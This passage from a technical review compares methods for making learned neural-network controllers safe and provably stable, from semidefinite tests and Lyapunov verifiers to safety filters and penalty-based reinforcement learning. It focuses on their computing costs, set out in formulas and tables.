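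A corrected theorem would still depend on assumptions that a finite sample cannot confirm, including the value of γ and the existence of a single long-run distribution of states. Applying it would also require fresh test data, because the algorithm keeps adjusting the policy and L until the test passes. The theorem would not guarantee anything about behavior during learning, or that the state stays out of an unsafe set.

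The only experiment uses a simulated cart-pole with three possible pushes. The new algorithm stabilized it from several starting positions, while the classic algorithm REINFORCE left the cart off target and the pole swinging. This is evidence that the training objective helps on one task, whether or not the theorem holds.

### When the penalties work

The main argument for these methods is that they can be used where proofs are not feasible. Most need no equations for the plant, and they accept any differentiable network. The 3D drone in the Koopman experiments has 12 state variables, compared with at most eight in the controllers verified by Yang et al. and Shi et al. The Fetch robot used lidar measurements to steer among moving people. In their review, Kushwaha and Biron find that research on safe reinforcement learning with Lyapunov and barrier functions has shifted decisively towards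 model-free methods since 2017. They also list as an open problem whether learned Lyapunov functions are valid outside the training data.

Penalties can greatly reduce unsafe behaviour. In *GUARD* (2023), a safe reinforcement learning benchmark, Lagrangian methods were the most effective family on safety overall, though they struggled to earn reward with robot arms. *Saute RL* adds the remaining cost budget to the state and penalizes the policy once that budget runs out. On a simulated driving task, this cut the average cost during training from 16.7 with an ordinary Lagrangian method to 0.2, and the 99th percentile from 64 to 0, with almost the same task score.

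Tetteh and Fleming tried the same idea and three other kinds of stricter constraint on their navigation task. With all four, the reward fell towards zero as the constraints tightened, while the worst tenth of runs still had costs above about 130, over five times the cost limit. On two simulated locomotion tasks with a speed limit, however, several methods brought the worst tenth within the cost limit and kept the reward. One was an ordinary Lagrangian method trained with a stricter cost limit than the one it had to meet.

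Their explanation is that runs with both low cost and high reward are common in locomotion but rare in navigation, where hazards may lie on the way to the goal. A stronger penalty can make a policy favour such runs if it already produces them, but it helps little if it rarely does.

Without a proof, an engineer has to rely on test runs, and it takes many runs to find a rare failure. If one run in a hundred fails, a test of 100 independent runs has a 37 per cent chance of finding no failures. It takes about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

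## What the guarantees cost in computing time

A guarantee takes computing time, and how much is acceptable depends on when the computation runs. A one-time proof can run overnight, while extra work at each learning step slows down training. Extra work at each control action has to fit within the sampling period, the time between one action and the next. This period is 0.2 seconds for the power grid and 0.02 seconds for the pendulum in the simulations of Gu and colleagues, and 0.001 seconds for the flexible rod of Junnarkar and colleagues.

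### Semidefinite programs during training

Weight projection solves SDPs inside the training loop. Most solvers use interior-point methods, and their work grows with the number of unknowns and the size of the matrices. For a plant with n states and a controller with m activations, Junnarkar and colleagues give these orders of growth:

- checking fixed weights: (n² + m)²(n + m)²
- projecting the weights: (n + m)⁶.

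The computing times for the check and the projection both equal the square of the number of unknowns times the square of the number of rows in the test matrix, and there are about n + m rows. The check solves only for a certificate, with about n² unknowns in P and one multiplier for each of the m neurons. The projection also solves for the weights, which can connect every state and neuron to every other, so it has about (n + m)² unknowns and its computing time grows with the sixth power of n + m. Gu and colleagues derive the same sixth power from solvers whose work grows with the cube of the number of unknowns.

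For a plant with two states, such as a pendulum, the formulas give:

| Neurons m | Check | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.3 × 10⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁷ |
| 32 | 1.5 × 10⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁹ |
| 64 | 2.0 × 10⁷ | 8.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 256 | 4.5 × 10⁹ | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |

The formulas leave out constant factors, so only the ratios between these figures are meaningful. Ratios within a column are more reliable than ratios between columns, because the two columns' constants may differ. Going from 16 to 256 neurons multiplies the work of a projection by about 8.7 million. If a projection and a check each took a tenth of a second with 16 neurons, then with 256 the projection would take ten days and the check about an hour. Even the ratios are approximate, because the formulas assume that n and m are much larger than the numbers of inputs and measurements.

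The check's advantage applies only as the number of neurons grows. If the plant gains states while the network stays the same size, both formulas eventually grow as n⁶.

The computing time is manageable for small controllers. Gu and colleagues used the commercial solver MOSEK on a machine with 36 processor cores, and their experiments finished in tens of minutes. For the pendulums, the cart, the arm and the vehicle, the controllers had 16 neurons and 16 memory variables, which meant about 1,000 unknowns per projection. The published learning curves cover 500 rounds, so each round, including its 6,000 simulated time steps, must have taken seconds.

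### Fewer and smaller projections

The check-first algorithm saves computing time by projecting only after a failed check, but each failure requires solving three more SDPs. With 16 neurons, the formulas imply that a projection takes about 260 times as long as a check, if the constants are similar. Projections would then take most of the time unless fewer than one check in several hundred fails.

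An engineer can also enforce the condition less often. For the pendulum, enforcing it at every fifth learning step would cut the SDP work by 80 per cent with little loss of performance. Enforcing it at every twentieth step would cut the work by 95 per cent but give a much worse controller.

Sparsity reduces the number of unknowns. In the general form, any neuron can feed into any other, but Junnarkar and colleagues point out that choosing a particular architecture fixes some of the connection weights at zero. With 256 neurons in four layers of 64, only 12,288 of the 65,536 possible connections remain. This cuts the total number of unknowns by a factor of five, so if the work grows with the square of the number of unknowns, it should fall by a factor of about 25. Doubling the number of neurons can more than cancel this reduction, because it multiplies the work of a projection by up to 64.

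With the soft penalty, each learning step needs only the largest eigenvalue of the test matrix, which standard methods find in time that grows with the cube of the number of rows. For 256 neurons, the cube is about 1.7 × 10⁷, while the corresponding figure for a projection is 2.9 × 10¹⁴. But Junnarkar and colleagues had to try four penalty weights on the pendulum to find a suitable one, which multiplies the training time. The final controller also still needs a check.

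Direct parameterization needs no SDP. The R2DN formula turns free parameters into weights by multiplying and inverting ordinary matrices, and the work grows with at most the cube of their size. The number of parameters can still become a problem because it grows with the square of the number of memory variables. Barbara and colleagues suggest two ways to make this growth linear, using either a low-rank matrix in place of X or many small linear systems in parallel, but they have not yet studied the effect of either change.

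### Running the finished controller

A controller trained with weight projection does not have to solve an SDP when it runs, because P and the multipliers appear only in the proof and the controller is a fixed set of weights. A controller of the kind Gu and colleagues trained, with 16 neurons, 16 memory variables, one measurement and one input, needs 833 multiplications and 16 tanh evaluations to compute an action.

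Junnarkar and colleagues left the connections from neuron to neuron unrestricted, so their controllers contain an equilibrium layer, and an iterative solver has to find its output at every call. The solver's running time depends on the weights. If each iteration halves the distance to the solution, an accuracy of one part in a million takes 20 iterations. If each iteration removes only a tenth of the distance, it takes 132. A program with a strict deadline may have to stop the solver early, but the stability proof assumes an exact solution. An engineer can avoid the problem by fixing enough connections at zero during training to leave an ordinary layered network.

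RENs can avoid iteration by letting each neuron receive signals only from earlier ones. The computer then calculates the outputs one at a time, in a single pass. This works well on an ordinary processor but not on a GPU, which is fast only when it can do many calculations at once. A GPU needs 200 sequential steps for a chain of 200 neurons, but only four if the neurons are arranged in four layers of 50, because it can compute each layer in one step. Training has the same problem, because the gradient passes back through the chain one neuron at a time.

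An R2DN has no equilibrium layer. Barbara and colleagues measured the difference on an NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090, using RENs of the faster, one-pass kind with similar numbers of parameters:

| Task | REN | R2DN | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling F-16 vibrations, per time step | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4 |
| Estimating a reaction-diffusion process, per time step | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0 |
| Controlling a linear plant, per time step | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7 |
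| Classifying scrambled digits, per image of 784 pixels | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3 |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, per image of 1,024 pixels | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5 |

The R2DN's speedups came with slightly worse results on the F-16 and CIFAR-10 tasks. In a controller with a sampling period of 1 millisecond, the REN's computation time of 767 microseconds would take up about 77 per cent of each period, and the R2DN's 16.8 microseconds would take up less than 2 per cent. With a period of 20 milliseconds, either network is fast enough.

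The bigger benefit may be in training, which runs the network at every step of long simulations and was up to ten times faster with R2DNs. The speedup was smaller for the reaction-diffusion process, where the networks learned from one-step-ahead predictions and so ran fewer times in each round.

R2DNs also scale better than RENs. Barbara and colleagues fitted networks of different sizes to the same wavy function and used the inverse of the test error as a measure of expressive power. As this measure rose, computing time grew much faster for RENs than for R2DNs. One reason is that a REN with k neurons needs about k² parameters for the connections between them, while an R2DN with L layers needs about k²/L. With the same number of parameters, a four-layer R2DN can therefore have twice as many neurons.

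These measurements all come from one powerful GPU. Many robots run their controllers on an ordinary processor, where a REN's one-pass calculation is much less of a disadvantage, so the speedup could be far smaller.

A Youla controller adds a base controller and an observer to the network, so computing each action includes running the plant model for one step. That step takes little computing time for a linear plant but may take longer for a complicated nonlinear one.

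### Proving a finished controller stable

A one-time proof has no deadline, but some proofs would take impractically long. The types of verifier described earlier have different limits.

The computing time of a sum-of-squares test depends on the number of monomials. The pendulum controller of Newton and Papachristodoulou has 25 neurons and the pendulum has two states, so a test has at least 27 variables. These give 406 monomials of degree 2 or less, and the test solves for a symmetric matrix with one row per monomial, which has 82,621 separate unknown entries. With 50 neurons, there are more than a million unknowns. A test can leave out monomials that seem unnecessary, but it may then miss a certificate.

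The number of ReLUs whose input could be either positive or negative limits what a mixed-integer solver can handle. Sixteen such ReLUs give 65,536 combinations of signs, and 32 give 4.3 billion. The solver can rule out most combinations without examining each one, but not always.

dReal is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, here a violation of the Lyapunov conditions. It runs only on ordinary processors. Li and colleagues say that SMT, mixed-integer and semidefinite methods, including sums of squares, typically scale poorly because they make little use of GPUs.

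Bound propagation was designed for GPUs, which can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Computing the bounds for one box takes about as long as one backward pass. *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2025) accordingly runs dReal on Intel Xeon processors for a quadratic Lyapunov function and α,β-CROWN on an NVIDIA H100 for a neural one.

The number of boxes is the main difficulty. Halving the width of every box in every direction multiplies their number by 4 with two state variables and by 256 with eight. In the experiments described above, bound propagation handled at most eight state variables, for the lidar drone.

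Tighter bounds reduce the number of boxes. dReal uses only the range of a function on a box, and the error of this range bound shrinks in proportion to the box's width h. The error of a good linear bound shrinks with h², and that of a bound based on a quadratic approximation with h³. Suppose the error must be below 0.001 throughout a cube with sides of length 1, and all constants are 1. A range bound then requires 1,000 boxes along each side, a linear bound 32 and a quadratic one 10. With six state variables, the totals are 10¹⁸, 10⁹ and 10⁶ boxes. Branch and bound needs far fewer, because it splits only the boxes on which the proof fails, but the ranking is the same.

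The verifier in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* uses higher-order bounds and processes many boxes at once on a GPU. It needs limits on the second and third derivatives of the Lyapunov function, which the paper derives from a limit on the network's slope. Limiting the slope makes verification faster but the network less flexible.

Li and colleagues describe several other ways to save time:

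- Before attempting a proof, α,β-CROWN searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, which can settle a bad candidate quickly. It then tries a single pass of bound propagation without any splitting.
- When it has to split a box, it can choose the direction that affects the bound most instead of the longest side. If the bound is 0.1x₁ + 3x₂ on a box 4 wide and 1 high, x₁ contributes 0.4 to the variation and x₂ contributes 3, so it splits the shorter side.
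- For a drone moving in a vertical plane, certified training made verification five times faster than training on counterexamples alone.

### Checking one linear piece at a time

α,β-CROWN bounds the Lyapunov network and the plant together, and these combined bounds can be loose on large boxes. *Hyperlyve* separates the two when V is a ReLU network, by checking each region where V is linear on its own. To show that V is positive on a region, it is enough to check the corners. The gradient of V is constant there, so the rate of change of V contains no nonlinearity except the plant's own, and branch and bound has an easier problem to solve. The regions are independent, so the computer can check many of them in parallel.

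The number of regions limits this approach and can grow quickly with the number of state variables. With two state variables, a hidden layer of 80 neurons can create at most 3,241 regions. With four, the maximum is about 1.7 million, and with six, about 326 million. These maximums are still far below the naive count of 2⁸⁰ sign combinations. Additional layers can divide the regions further.

The first version of *Hyperlyve*, for networks with one hidden layer, took 1,519 seconds (about 25 minutes) to verify a network with 80 neurons. α,β-CROWN timed out on the same network without proving or disproving anything. The first version of *Hyperlyve* was guaranteed to be correct only if it sampled the states densely enough. The newer version removes this condition, handles deep networks and lists the regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools. Both comparisons concern ReLU Lyapunov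 functions, for which *Hyperlyve* was built, so they do not show that it is faster for the smooth or quadratic functions that α,β-CROWN can also verify.

No verifier is likely to be fast in every case. *Hyperlyve* proves that verifying a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete. A state where the function fails the Lyapunov conditions is quick to check once found, but no known method can always rule out such states in polynomial time. Certified training and better bounds make typical cases easier to verify, but they don't change the worst case.

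### Exploration with a statistical model

The method of Berkenkamp and colleagues repeats its proof during learning as data arrive. Each proof checks a grid of states. With 100 points along each axis, the grid has 10,000 points for two state variables, 10⁸ for four and 10¹² for six. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability also usually works on a grid, and the same growth limits how many state variables it can handle.

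The Gaussian process adds computing time that grows with the number of measurements. With N measurements, a standard calculation takes about N³ operations to prepare and another N² for the variance at each grid point. This is manageable for the 50 measurements in the pendulum experiment, but 1,000 measurements require about a million operations per point. SafeOpt needs less computation because its grid covers only the tuned parameters, not the states. Tuning three gains takes a million points at the same resolution, however complicated the plant is. CoLSafe needs even less computation because its weighted average takes about N operations per point and no matrix calculation.

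### Filters within the sampling period

A filter needs almost no computing time when the barrier or Lyapunov condition is a single linear inequality. For a drone with four motors, the closed-form correction takes about 12 multiplications, plus the work of evaluating the plant model and the gradient of the barrier. With several constraints, the filter has to solve a small quadratic program.

A filter that simulates a backup controller runs the model and the controller once for each step of its horizon, so its running time is predictable, which a strict deadline requires.

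Predictive filters take the most computing time because they search for a plan. Suppose a drone has 12 states and 4 inputs, and the filter plans 20 steps ahead. With a linear model, a solver that treats all 80 future inputs as one block needs on the order of 80³, or about 510,000, operations per iteration. A solver that uses the fact that each state depends only on the one before needs on the order of 20 × 16³, or about 82,000. With a horizon of 100 steps, the figures are 64 million and 410,000. Using this structure therefore saves the most work for long horizons, which also give the learner the most freedom. With a nonlinear model, the filter usually has to solve several such problems for each action.

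Under an exact model, a missed deadline costs some performance but not the guarantee, because the filter can fall back on its last plan.

Using the filter during training can take more computing time than using it afterwards. If each call takes 5 milliseconds, filtering takes about 83 minutes over a million training steps. That is a small share of the training time on hardware, where the robot's own motion takes longer, but it can be most of the training time in a fast simulator. Algorithms that differentiate through the filter must also compute its derivative.

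Penalties and average constraints add no computation per action. Training with them usually involves an extra network that predicts costs or acts as a Lyapunov function, and the engineer can discard this network afterwards.

### The methods side by side

In the table, n is the number of plant states and m is the number of activations. Each guarantee holds only under its method's assumptions.

| Method | Guarantee | Model needed | Extra work in training | Proof | Work per action |
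|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite test | Stability of the final controller | Linear part and bounds on the rest | None | One SDP, of order (n² + m)²(n + m)² | Network |
| Weight projection | Stability of every projected controller while its weights are fixed | Linear part and bounds on the rest | Repeated SDPs, of order (n + m)⁶ | Part of training | Network, sometimes with an equilibrium layer |
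| Youla with a REN or R2DN | Stability for all weights | Full model, base controller and observer, plus an error bound if the model is inexact | Matrix formulas, at most cubic in matrix size | None beyond the base design | Network, base controller and observer |
| Learned Lyapunov function | Stability from a verified region | Full equations | Search for violations, or bounds on many boxes | Can grow exponentially with the number of state variables | Network |
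| Exploration with a Gaussian process | Stability during learning, with high probability | Approximate model, Lipschitz constants and norm bound | Cubic in the number of measurements, plus a grid of states | Repeated during learning | Policy |
| SafeOpt and its variants | Safety of every trial, with high probability or under a known Lipschitz constant | None, but a safe start and a bound on how fast safety can change | One trial per measurement, plus a grid of parameters | None | Tuned controller |
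| Barrier or Lyapunov filter | Safety or stability under every action | Model with an error bound | One correction per step | Validity of the barrier or Lyapunov function | Closed form or small quadratic program |
| Predictive filter | Safety under every action | Model with an error bound | One planning problem per step | Small safe set and its controller | Planning problem |
| Penalty or average constraint | None for certain | Usually none | Usually one extra network | None, so many test runs | Network |
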